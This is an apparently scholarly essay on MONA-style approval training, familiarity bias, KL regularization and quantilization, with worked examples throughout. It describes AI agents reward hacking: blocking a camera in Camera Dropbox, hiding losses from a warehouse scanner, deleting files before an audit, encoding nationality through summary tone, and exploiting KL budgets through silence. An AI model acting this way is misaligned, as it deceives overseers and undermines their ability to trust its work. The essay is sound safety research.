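An agent that stalled within 200 points of its overseer would support Byrnes, because it would mean that being able to recognise good moves adds little to being able to find them, even in a game where overseers can see everything. If the agent reached professional strength, that would be the first solid evidence over a long task for Lindner's claim that evaluation is easier than invention. A superhuman result would be surprising, and would mean that hundreds of small improvements, each visible to an amateur, can add up to play that no human can match. The agent could also end up weaker than the amateur while earning excellent scores, which would mean it had found positions that the value function overrates, probably ones unlike any that amateurs reach.

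Repeating the experiment with stronger overseers would be even more informative. If a 5-dan overseer produces an agent 300 points stronger than herself, but a professional produces one only 50 points stronger, then the advantage of judging moves over playing them shrinks as judges improve. Researchers could also have each overseer play the games herself with the same look-ahead, to test whether training on her scores adds anything.

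The simpler version of the experiment would measure the capability ceiling but largely miss familiarity bias, because a value function trained on the results of amateur games has no bias against strange moves as such, although its foresight is limited. To measure the bias, researchers would have to ask real amateurs to score a mix of strange and ordinary moves whose true value a modern engine had estimated, then check whether the amateurs underrate the strange ones more than their general skill would predict.

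### What Go leaves out

The reward in Go is perfectly specified, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, so every move an overseer wrongly rejects is a pure loss. A test on Go can therefore measure how much approval training reduces performance, but not its benefits.

Go also makes oversight relatively easy. Overseers can see the whole position, take moves back on a study board, and try the same position a hundred times. Even ten years later, they can check their judgments with an engine. A manager who rejects her agent's strange business plan usually never learns what it would have earned, so she can't correct her expectations as Go players have. If overseers hold a Go agent far below its potential, they will probably do worse at overseeing business agents. A good result in Go would be weaker evidence about business, because it might depend on these advantages.

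Researchers could also use Go to test safety by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. For example, the scoring program might count a corner twice whenever a rare pattern of stones appeared on the other side of the board. Ordinary RL would probably learn to build the pattern, but an amateur overseer who didn't know about the flaw would see no reason to approve the pattern's first stones. Researchers could still use the true rules to measure how well each agent played real Go, so one experiment could count both the brilliant moves an overseer rejects and the hacks she prevents.

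## How the bias compares with KL regularization and quantilization

An agent whose overseer distrusts unfamiliar actions will tend to act as people usually do. KL regularization and quantilization are designed to produce the same tendency. Both start from a base policy, which gives each possible action a probability and often comes from a model trained to imitate people. They let the agent pursue reward while limiting how far it can depart from those probabilities. If familiarity bias did the same thing, approval training would take a lot of effort to get a result that a formula can provide.

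Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* gives a simple reason for keeping an AI close to human behaviour. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction, so an AI that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person. But a perfect imitator is no better than the people it copies, so designers add a reward and have to decide how strongly the agent should pursue it.

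### A penalty for leaving the base policy

KL regularization takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Let $p(a)$ be the base policy's probability for action $a$, $\pi(a)$ the agent's probability and $r(a)$ the reward, which could be an overseer's approval. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

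The first sum is the agent's average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the agent matches the base policy exactly. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes departures from that policy.

To find the best probabilities, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(a) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{p(a)} + \beta\ln Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

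$$\beta\ln Z \;-\; \beta\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}$$

The agent can't change $Z$. The remaining sum is the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the agent does best by choosing $\pi^*$. Each action's probability is then proportional to its base probability times $e^{r(a)/\beta}$.

Take move 37, with Google's figure of 1 in 10,000 as its base probability, and suppose a rival move has a base probability of 0.3. The rival starts out 3,000 times as likely. The agent will play the two moves equally often only if the reward for move 37 is higher by

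$$\beta\ln 3000 \approx 8\beta$$

If the reward is the chance of winning in percentage points and $\beta$ is 1, move 37 has to be 8 points better than its rival for the agent to play it as often. With an advantage of 2 points, the agent would still play the rival about 400 times as often. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would reduce the required advantage to 0.8 points, but an equally improbable hack would then also need to gain only 0.8 points from a flaw in the reward.

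*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), a robotics paper, notes that a hard KL constraint can severely restrict an agent whose base policy is poor. Some training methods therefore loosen the constraint over time. The paper adds that the KL penalty gives only limited safety guarantees during training.

### A cap on every action

Under a KL penalty, a large enough reward can make any action likely, as long as its base probability isn't zero. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter limit in 2015. Her quantilizer ranks actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones whose base probabilities add up to a fraction $q$. It then picks one at random, in proportion to their base probabilities, so no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base policy.

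With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer plays move 37 at most

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.01} = 1\%$$

of the time, even if the move is certain to win. If the rival is the second-best move, it takes the other 99%.

In return, the cap limits the damage from anything the score leaves out. Let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of an action, which is never negative, and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's probability of choosing it. Then

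$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

so the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, this means at most 10 times the cost for $q = 0.1$ and 100 times for $q = 0.01$. If a clerk's unnoticed errors cost $50 a day on average, a quantilizer based on her habits with $q = 0.01$ could cost up to $5,000 a day. According to *When to use quantilization*, an agent can't get a higher average score than this without letting some action become more than $1/q$ times as likely.

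A KL limit restrains the agent only on average. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a KL divergence from its base policy of at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. An agent limited only by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats could play move 37 about 57% of the time. It could take a catastrophic action just as often if that action were equally rare under the base policy.

The quantilizer's guarantee weakens over long tasks. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps with $q = 0.1$, some sequences of actions could become ten billion times as likely as under the base policy. Quantilizing once over whole plans would keep the factor at 10, but someone would have to score whole plans. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with several steps and shows that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary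 optimization.

The guarantee also assumes that hidden effects can only be bad. *When to use quantilization* points out that if they could be good or bad without limit, only plain imitation would give any guarantee. When quantilization beats imitation, it is because some actions are both fairly common among people and much better than average, so it gains little from a brilliant action that people rarely take.

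### Adding familiarity bias to the penalty

Now suppose an overseer's approval contains a familiarity term, so that an action she would fairly value at $v(a)$ gets the score

$$r(a) = v(a) + \alpha\ln p(a)$$

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so she marks rare actions down. A larger $\alpha$ means a stronger bias. If training also includes a KL penalty, the best probabilities are proportional to

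$$p(a)\,e^{(v(a)+\alpha\ln p(a))/\beta} \;=\; p(a)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{v(a)/\beta}$$

Move 37 now matches its rival only if its true advantage is $(\alpha+\beta)\ln 3000$, or about $8(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha = \beta$, this is about $16\beta$, twice what the KL penalty alone requires. The table shows how often an agent choosing between these two moves would play move 37.

| True advantage of move 37 | KL penalty, fair scores | KL penalty, biased scores ($\alpha = \beta$) | Quantilizer ($q = 0.01$), fair scores |
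|---|---|---|---|
| 4β | 1.8% | 0.0006% | 1% |
| 8β | 50% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 12β | 98% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 16β | 99.97% | 50% | 1% |

KL regularization keeps the agent near human behaviour, but the bias makes it more conventional than the people it learned from. If all actions are equally good, a KL-regularized agent with fair scores behaves exactly like the base policy. When the scores are biased and $\alpha = \beta$, the agent squares the base probabilities, so if people choose one opening three times as often as another, the agent chooses it nine times as often.

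Reducing the KL penalty doesn't solve this, because the required advantage never falls below $8\alpha$. With no KL penalty, the agent takes the action with the highest biased score. *When to use quantilization* notes that agents maximizing a mixture of reward and log-probability tend to settle on one fixed action, with no limit on its hidden cost. Such a bias can therefore rule out many brilliant moves without providing a quantilizer's guarantee.

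In a quantilizer, the same bias changes only the ranking. If move 37 is better than its rival by less than $8\alpha$, the rival ranks above it and fills the whole top 1%, so the quantilizer never plays move 37.

The double penalty probably already affects some chat models, because human raters tend to prefer typical text and developers often add a KL penalty to the raters' scores. Lindner told Filan that the usual training from human feedback is "kind of MONA already", because it typically optimizes a single response.

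### Rare actions and actions with no visible use

The formula treats an action as unfamiliar whenever its base probability is low. KL regularization and quantilization likewise restrain actions that the base policy rarely takes. Approval restrains actions that the overseer can't see to be useful, so an overseer who judges usefulness can do better by approving a rare action when its usefulness is clear.

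Suppose an agent keeps a company's accounts, and its base policy comes from human bookkeepers. To find a three-dollar error that recurs every month, the agent proposes recalculating every invoice from the past ten years. Bookkeepers would almost never do this, so a strong KL penalty or a quantilizer would nearly rule it out. But the overseer can see that the check would find the error and take only a few minutes, so she approves it.

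The agent then proposes to delete last month's working files, which bookkeepers do 20% of the time. Suppose deleting them hides mistakes from a later audit and so raises the agent's reward. Under ordinary RL with a KL penalty, the agent can learn to delete the files every time with a KL divergence of only $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that ranked actions by the reward they eventually brought would also delete the files every time. An approval-trained agent wouldn't learn to do this if the overseer couldn't see how it would help with the accounts.

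Familiarity bias makes approval more like KL regularization. A biased overseer might reject the invoice check, which is a good idea, because nobody works that way, and approve the deletion, which is a hack, because it is routine. Marking down unfamiliar actions is therefore a poor substitute for asking what an action is for, even if safety is all that matters.

Farquhar and colleagues criticise KL regularization on similar grounds. They write that distance from the base policy has no direct connection to how dangerous, hard to supervise, or surprising an action is. The penalty is based on probability, and an improbable action can still be unsurprising. For example, a polite sentence of twenty words can have a probability below one in a billion because so many other polite sentences would do as well.

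They also argue that it is hard to choose the strength of the penalty if the overseer can't detect reward hacking. A designer who can recognise hacks can raise $\beta$ until the hacking stops, but one who can't has no way to tell when the penalty is strong enough. They make a similar objection to quantilization, which requires a designer to choose both $q$ and the right base distribution. MONA also requires tuning, because its designer has to choose steps small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm in any one of them.

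For agents that write text, the KL penalty may hardly affect plans. A commenter on the post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, keeping a model from producing gibberish but not from writing "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead to blatant reward hacking. If so, it would also do little to stop a brilliant plan written in ordinary sentences. In Go, each action is a move, so the penalty applies directly to the strategy.

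The post notes that the penalty limits changes in actions, although designers want to limit changes in outcomes. For example, an extra zero in a payment instruction barely changes the text but multiplies the payment by ten.

### How much protection does the KL penalty give?

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examined a more basic weakness. Designers want an agent to behave much like people they trust, but in practice they keep it close to a model that predicts those people's behavior. A careful predictor can't be certain about situations it hasn't seen, so it assigns some probability to actions those people would never take.

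For example, suppose trusted people never take a certain action, but the predictor gives it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. An agent can therefore be close to a good predictor of trusted people without being close to the people themselves.

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any such explanation, there is another that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible reward. Both fit past data equally well, so the data can't reduce the second explanation's weight relative to the first. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program,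 the second explanation keeps at least about a millionth of the first one's weight.

An agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then pursuing reward as the second explanation predicts. The resulting KL divergence is at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long the agent continues, even if the people in the training data would never behave that way. More data helps very little, because some simple event will always be new. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

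No one can build the idealized imitator, so the researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original model played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive another model judged the student's replies to be. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token (a short piece of text), but the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy whose reward far exceeded the penalty. They then gave it a strict KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

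The agents, acting as teachers, learned to say nothing. Their silence encouraged the student to stay silent too, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agents used much of their KL budget at the start to establish this pattern, and continuing it used very little more. The agent with a 20-nat budget also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's about 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

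A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base policy does only once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to a student's remarks. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behaviour than its budget seemed to allow.

A limit on total KL is bad for capability as well as for safety, because it can block a series of separate good ideas while allowing one simple hack to continue indefinitely. Playing move 37 with certainty adds $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats, of KL. A limit of 10 nats would allow one such move, or a simple bad habit that lasts the whole conversation. Three unrelated moves like it would require almost 28 nats.

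The experiment involved only a few training runs, and the researchers did not establish that high-reward behaviour tends to be simple in general, as the theory suggests it does. The teacher's silence was also easy to notice. An overseer who scored each turn for usefulness would probably have rejected it, but a designer who noticed it could also have corrected the reward. In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader suspected that such behaviour would look strange in a high-level summary even when its KL penalty was low, but said someone would have to test this.

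Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models used KL regularization, and Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) repeated the claim in the conference version. The claim may not hold for more recent reasoning models, which developers train to work through long problems before answering. Developers often keep their training methods private, and even the MONA paper omits details of its RL procedure as proprietary. Some methods limit only how far each update moves the agent from its previous version, so thousands of small updates can take it far from the base policy. A new model may therefore have no KL penalty, and having one doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

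### Pessimistic agents

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers every explanation of human behaviour that is still credible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, while another gives them 70% and 30%. The imitator assigns them 70% and 10%, and asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time.

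If the true explanation is among the credible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would, so an agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator also stays within 10 nats of the person. The imitator asks for help less often over time, but nobody knows how to build a practical version of it. Cohen and colleagues also accept a capability ceiling. They offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but admit they don't have one to the best possible performance.

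Cohen and Hutter applied the same pessimism to agents that seek reward. In the interview with Lindner, Filan describes an agent that knows rewards can range from 0 to 1 billion and has always received at least 900 million. The agent avoids unusual actions because they might bring almost no reward. In another version, the agent hands control to a person whenever it expects a low reward, and is guaranteed in theory to do at least as well as that person. These agents have something like familiarity bias in their own decision-making, whereas an approval-trained agent gets it from its overseer.

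Filan also mentions an agent that chooses the best action among those a person has at least some minimum chance of taking. If its designers set that minimum at 1 in 10,000, it could play move 37 every time. But it could also take any harmful action that was equally rare, so its safety would depend on people almost never doing anything terrible.

Filan tentatively ranks most conservative agents below MONA in performance, MONA below quantilizers, and quantilizers below unrestricted optimization. He adds that quantilizers are harder to set up and that it is unclear which percentile is safe. Lindner agrees that MONA can probably outperform the conservative methods, because approval lets an agent plan ahead while optimizing cautiously. But he sees no clear winner between MONA and quantilization, since designers can adjust both to trade safety for performance.

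Lindner's answer is more convincing than a fixed ranking of the two methods. A quantilizer with $q = 1$ imitates its base policy, and as $q$ falls toward 0 it approaches an unrestricted optimizer over the actions people might take. MONA's performance likewise depends on how good its overseer is. Lindner would like to see an experiment that compares them. A fair comparison would have to adjust both methods until the agents hacked equally often, then measure how well each did the intended task.

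## Can the ceiling be raised without bringing reward hacking back?

A designer can try to raise MONA's ceiling by improving the overseer's foresight or by counting more of the later rewards in training. Either change can bring back multi-step reward hacking if it gives an action's real results more influence over what the agent learns.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Suppose an agent runs a warehouse, and its reward rises with each order shipped on time and falls with each item recorded as missing. It proposes to clear the shelves nearest the loading dock. This might be a good idea, since its robots could sort orders in the empty space, but it might also be the start of a hack, because the scanner that records missing stock only covers those shelves.

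The most cautious overseer asks how she would finish the job herself. She has no use for the empty space, so she gives the plan a low score whatever the reason for leaving that space. She approves only steps she could build on, which gives the strongest protection against reward hacking.

The overseer can approve more steps if she assumes that the agent will also take the steps that follow. She may then see how the agent's robots could use space that her human staff couldn't. Farquhar and colleagues prefer this version and used it in their main language-model experiments. It remains fairly safe as long as she approves only steps whose purpose she understands, but she now has to guess what the agent will do next.

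She can also leave the prediction to someone who knows more, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome. She can then approve plans that she can't follow, as long as the predictor understands them. However, she now has to trust the predictor. Traders who noticed the scanner would bet on a high reward, because they profit from predicting the reward correctly and gain nothing by reporting the trick. She would then unknowingly approve a hack. A research team is probably safer than a market, because she can ask it to explain how the plan would work.

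The overseer can try a proposed step, such as clearing the shelves, instead of predicting its value. She carries it out in an accurate simulator or in reality, then runs the warehouse herself and bases her approval on the reward she gets. This lets her approve steps whose benefits she couldn't foresee but can obtain once they have been taken. But she may also complete a hack by accident, because recorded losses fall once the shelves are empty, no matter who is in charge. The agent also has an incentive to nudge her towards whatever completes the hack.

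If the agent finishes the job in the simulator, almost any plan that works there can win approval, including plans that nobody understands. With a perfect simulator, the incentives would be similar to those of ordinary RL. An imperfect one offers a little protection, because the agent gains nothing from exploiting features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. If the simulated warehouse has no scanner, the agent won't learn to hide losses from the real one.

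Finally, the overseer could calculate approval from the real outcome, which would let through everything that ordinary RL favours and remove MONA's protection.

An overseer can estimate the $V^E$ of Theorem C.4 by predicting how well she would finish a job. Actually finishing the job measures $V^E$ more accurately but makes her approval less safe, because the measurement includes rewards from hacks she completed without noticing, while her prediction leaves out any hack she hasn't thought of. The theorem's guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it applies to observed reward, which includes the reward from those hacks. More accurate approval can therefore raise the ceiling while weakening the protection against reward hacking.

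### Approval from a frozen model

The loan task is direct evidence of this. In the main experiment, MONA agents made their decisions without using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they scored the first step. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the language model, had it accept or reject the applicant, and used the reward for that decision as approval.

The MONA agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's loan decisions changed.

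Suppose the frozen model rejects 80% of applicants with a gloomy summary and 30% of those with a neutral one. Every English applicant has a "reject" label, so rejecting one earns a point and accepting one loses a point. For an English applicant, a gloomy summary earns $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ on average, and a neutral one earns $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. Training therefore favours gloomy summaries for English applicants, even though it credits each summary only with its own score. The frozen model doesn't need to learn anything, because the agent exploits the model's existing reaction to gloomy text.

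One of MONA's inventors had earlier proposed a similar scheme for improving a model's written reasoning, and described it in a comment on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. A strong model writes the next step, a weaker model continues from there, and the strong model's reward depends on how well the weaker one does. He thought the scheme might have an advantage over MONA because real outcomes would inform the scores, but warned that the strong model might manipulate the weaker one into a multi-step hack. The loan result suggests this is a serious risk.

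Showing overseers an outcome can still help with single-step hacks. The MONA paper cites a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce chatbot flattery by showing overseers the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. An overseer who sees that bad advice cost the user money is less likely to reward it for sounding pleasant. Farquhar and colleagues think that, with future superhuman models, it will be safer to keep outcomes out of approval and deal with flattery by other means, such as scalable oversight.

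### Foreseeing the result but not the route

Filan explains more generally when foresight does harm. Suppose the extra profit from the sales agent's odd scheme comes from doctored accounts. An overseer who foresees neither the profit nor the fraud gives the scheme a low score, and so does one who foresees both. But an overseer who foresees only the profit gives it a high score, and training teaches the agent to commit fraud. Filan calls this partial foresight a "middle zone of knowledge", in which an overseer is worse off than if she had foreseen nothing.

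Filan was partly following the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that myopic training can reward long-term schemes when the overseer wrongly imagines how they will turn out. In the example Filan recalled, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer approves it because she imagines the finished book selling well, but she doesn't realise that the book will be propaganda for AI.

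Lindner agreed that overseers in the middle zone would do badly, but he expects few to be there. He thinks an overseer will more likely miss the good result altogether, or see both the result and what is wrong with it. He couldn't think of a convincing story in which someone predicts the future very well but doesn't notice that the path is bad. In reply to Ngo's argument, he said that an agent that was already scheming might exploit its overseer's imagination, but that training was much less likely to produce such an agent, because each small change along the way would have to look good to the overseer.

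Lindner accepted that a prediction market could put an overseer in the middle zone. Filan added the case of an AI that hands its task to another powerful optimizer, such as a computer program or a company. The overseer may correctly predict that the optimizer will reach its target, but not know how. Lindner replied that the overseer would in effect be approving in advance anything that served the target. He said a designer has to avoid this, but he had no general method for doing so. Filan thinks a ban on creating optimizers would be hard to enforce, because even talking with friends is a bit like creating one.

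Lindner's reply is most convincing when an overseer predicts a result by thinking through the steps that lead to it. But people often predict results from a track record. An overseer who has seen ten of an agent's strange plans make money has good reason to expect the eleventh to make money too, but may have no idea how it will work. The same is true of the expert who approves a chess sacrifice because the agent usually finds a follow-up. Overseers may therefore drift into the middle zone as they get used to a successful agent. They can avoid this by approving a plan only when they understand how it will produce the predicted result, but they will then reject some excellent plans.

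### Counting more than one step

The other way to raise the ceiling is to lengthen the optimization horizon. Farquhar and colleagues define a version of MONA that counts rewards over $M$ steps and then adds approval. If the notation is adjusted so that $M = 1$ gives ordinary MONA, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) \;+\; r^A(s_{i+M-1}, a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

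When $M$ covers the whole episode, training is essentially ordinary RL. A longer horizon can overcome familiarity bias because a reward that arrives within $M$ steps counts directly. If an unfamiliar tool produces a reward after three steps and $M$ is 4, the agent can learn to use it even if the overseer would have disapproved of picking it up.

The researchers tested horizons from 1 to 50 in Camera Dropbox, the grid task in which an agent can block a camera and push two boxes into a hole instead of one. The agent receives 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If pushing in one box takes 6 steps, and blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 16, the honest plan scores 0.94 and the hack scores 1.84. But the agent gains from blocking the camera only if the second box falls in within the horizon. With perfect approval, the agent behaved well at a horizon of 1 and hacked at long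 horizons. It began hacking at shorter horizons when it started from positions where the hack took fewer steps.

The scoring also explains why random noise in the approval made agents less competent at a horizon of 1. Without noise, a step towards the goal is worth only 0.02 more than a step away, while the noise in some tests had a standard deviation of 0.9. A longer horizon helped because the real reward for pushing in a box then counted directly. Lindner recalled that a horizon of about 5 to 15 steps still gave good behaviour without hacking when approval was noisy, and said noise did far less damage than he had expected.

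A designer therefore has a range of safe and useful horizons to choose from. A worse overseer raises the bottom of the range, because the agent has to look further ahead to make up for her mistakes. The top depends on the length of the hack and hardly changes with the overseer. In a variant of the task, the boxes blocked only part of the camera's view, so a hack could require one, two or three boxes. The more boxes it required, the longer the horizon could safely be. But this relationship is hard to use in practice, because a designer who doesn't know what the hacks are can't know how long the shortest one takes.

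Very noisy approval led to more reward hacking than no approval did, presumably because random scores sometimes favour blocking the camera. Without approval, however, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

Lindner considered random noise fairly benign, since a random error is unlikely to favour the particular sequence of steps a subtle hack requires. He was more worried about an overseer whose systematic bias happens to reward the first steps of a hack, which he regarded as an open question. The approval in the noise tests also came from a policy that never hacks, so it gave no credit for the second box. The tests therefore concern overseers who don't see where the hack leads, and don't show what happens when an overseer foresees the reward but not the hack.

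### When a longer horizon does worse

A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent chooses between two paths. Lindner's illustration of it to Filan used rewards like these:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts one step takes the upper path and ends up with 91. An agent that counts two steps gets −9 for the upper path and +9 for the lower, so it takes the lower path and ends up with −91. An agent that counts all three steps takes the upper path again.

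The agents in this example receive no approval. If an accurate overseer scored the second step, she would add 100 to the upper path and subtract 100 from the lower one, and the two-step agent would choose correctly. The example therefore shows a risk of lengthening the horizon when approval is missing or poor.

The horizon isn't a strict safety limit either. An agent with a horizon of $M$ can still carry out a longer hack if preparing for it happens to earn reward within $M$ steps. Rewards beyond the horizon also affect the agent indirectly. If $M$ is 2, the reward at step 3 affects what the agent learns to do at step 2, and this affects which action looks best at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be milder than that of optimizing the later rewards directly, but say it is hard to predict.

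Lindner said the team never found assumptions they were happy with that would guarantee good behaviour. Filan suggested assuming that each reward tends to be close to the one before it, which would make the sudden reversals in the table unlikely. That assumption seems reasonable for many tasks, but a hack often involves such a reversal. For example, doctored accounts may bring in profits every quarter until an auditor finds them.

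### A learned overseer in Camera Dropbox

The approval in these grid tests came from a policy that already knew how to do the task properly. A real overseer wouldn't have that advantage. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to replace this exact approval, which he calls "oracle" approval, with scores from a model trained on examples. Heath is an independent researcher, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed.

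His learned overseer consists of two simple classifiers trained on actions sampled from earlier runs. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

| Training method | Hacked | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
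| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |
| MONA, noisy exact approval | Not reported | Not reported |
| MONA, deliberately misspecified approval | Not reported | Not reported |

The figures for ordinary RL and exact approval come from results Google DeepMind released with its code. Heath confirmed the contrast in those files but did not repeat the long neural-network training behind them. He reran the simpler version of the experiment, which calculates the best actions without a neural network.

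The 11.9% for the agent with an imperfect overseer may reflect its short training rather than a severe ceiling. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million. He also ran most settings only once, so luck may have affected the result. He acknowledges that the agent may have avoided hacking because it failed at nearly everything, and that longer training might bring either competence or hacking.

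Weak training is therefore the simpler explanation. Giving an agent exact approval for the same 1,536 steps would test it. If that agent also did the task only about 12% of the time, the learned overseer would not be the cause of the low rate. If it did much better, the learned scores would be the cause, and training on them for a million steps would show whether they impose a lasting ceiling. Heath's plan included exact approval at small budgets, but the only rates he gives for it are from the released results.

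His overseer also learned from examples labelled as hacks. MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack, so even a successful result would not have shown whether it works in those cases. A more demanding experiment would train the overseer only on honest runs, then check whether it withheld approval from the first step of a hack.

The original team is unlikely to provide these results soon. One member commented on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post that the core team had moved on to other projects and hoped others would continue the work.

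### Larger steps

Designers can also let the agent take larger steps, so that the overseer has more to look at before she scores. Lindner suggested to Filan that the overseer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour of work, instead of its final result after a day. Shah likewise recommended that a computer-using agent take perhaps 100 clicks or keystrokes between scores. After an hour, an agent with a strange idea may have run a small experiment on it. The overseer then has better evidence about the idea than she would have had at the start, so a larger step can reduce her uncertainty.

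MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, MONA prevented agents from writing trivial tests because it scored the tests separately from the program. If the researchers had treated writing the tests and the program as one step and added up the rewards, MONA would have been the same as ordinary RL.

*SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the gap between success on the measured task and success on the real task grew from 26.4% with a budget of 10 steps to 57.8% with a budget of 100. This is only indirect evidence, because the budget limited how long the agents could work, not how far training passed rewards back. Still, it suggests that measured scores become a less reliable guide to agents' work when the agents work for longer.

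Lindner would choose the largest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or start a plan that people can't undo. Farquhar and colleagues add that overseers must be able to evaluate the step accurately. Both limits tighten as agents get stronger, because a stronger agent can do more harm, and hide more, in the same amount of time. Oversight would then have to improve just to keep the ceiling where it is.

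### Explanations and debate

An agent can also try to win approval for a strange action by explaining it. Suppose that one in five strange plans is good, and that 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones come with a convincing explanation. An overseer who hears a convincing explanation should then raise her estimate that the plan is good from 20% to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 43\%$$

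Suppose training rewards convincing explanations until 90% of bad plans have one too. She then learns nothing from a convincing explanation, so her estimate should return to 20%. If her estimate stays at 43%, approval has become easier to win, but she is no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

She can avoid this by relying on the parts of an explanation that she can check, such as a calculation or a Go variation that she tries to refute. But even a true explanation can leave something out. The warehouse agent could correctly show that empty shelves speed up sorting without mentioning the scanner. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) takes a stricter approach, prompting a model that looks for hacking to focus on what an agent's answer does and not to treat the agent's explanations as faithful. A MONA overseer can't fully follow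 this advice because she scores an action before its later effects are known.

Debate gives another AI a reason to look for what the explanation left out. In Biddulph's proposal, where AI debaters argue over which of two next steps is better, a debater could point out that a step seems irrelevant and may contain a hidden message. In the loan task, a debater might have noticed that English applicants kept getting gloomier summaries than Welsh applicants with similar finances. Debate therefore reduces the overseer's uncertainty more than explanation does, as long as she can tell sound objections from clever but unsound ones.

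Biddulph thinks it is fairly safe to assume this for agents that are not yet superhuman and whose reasoning is shorter than about a million tokens. He accepts that beyond those limits a rater could become so confused that her scores are unrelated to real success. He would use copies of the agent as debaters, unless there was reason to fear they would collude. His human rater also sees the intended solution to each problem, which she wouldn't have if the agent were doing original research.

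Debate also takes a lot of compute. A reader of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues imagined an agent taking a trillion small actions of about 10 tokens each, with 10,000 tokens of debate about each action. The debates would take 1,000 times as many tokens as the actions. If each step contained 100 actions and the debates stayed the same length, they would take only 10 times as many, though the debaters would have more to check in each debate.

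### Training the evaluator

Another reader proposed letting the evaluator learn from experience. A strong model would suggest ideas to a weaker model that people trust more, and would earn reward only when the weaker model approved them. The weaker model would decide what to do and gradually learn which ideas worked. The reader hoped it would then approve good ideas that a fixed evaluator would reject for lack of experience.

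Shah objected that a weaker model trained to succeed at the task would learn to accept all the stronger model's advice, and would no longer restrain it. The reader replied that every idea would then get full marks, so the stronger model's reward would become useless and the model would start producing impressive nonsense. The weaker model could reward only ideas it could predict would succeed.

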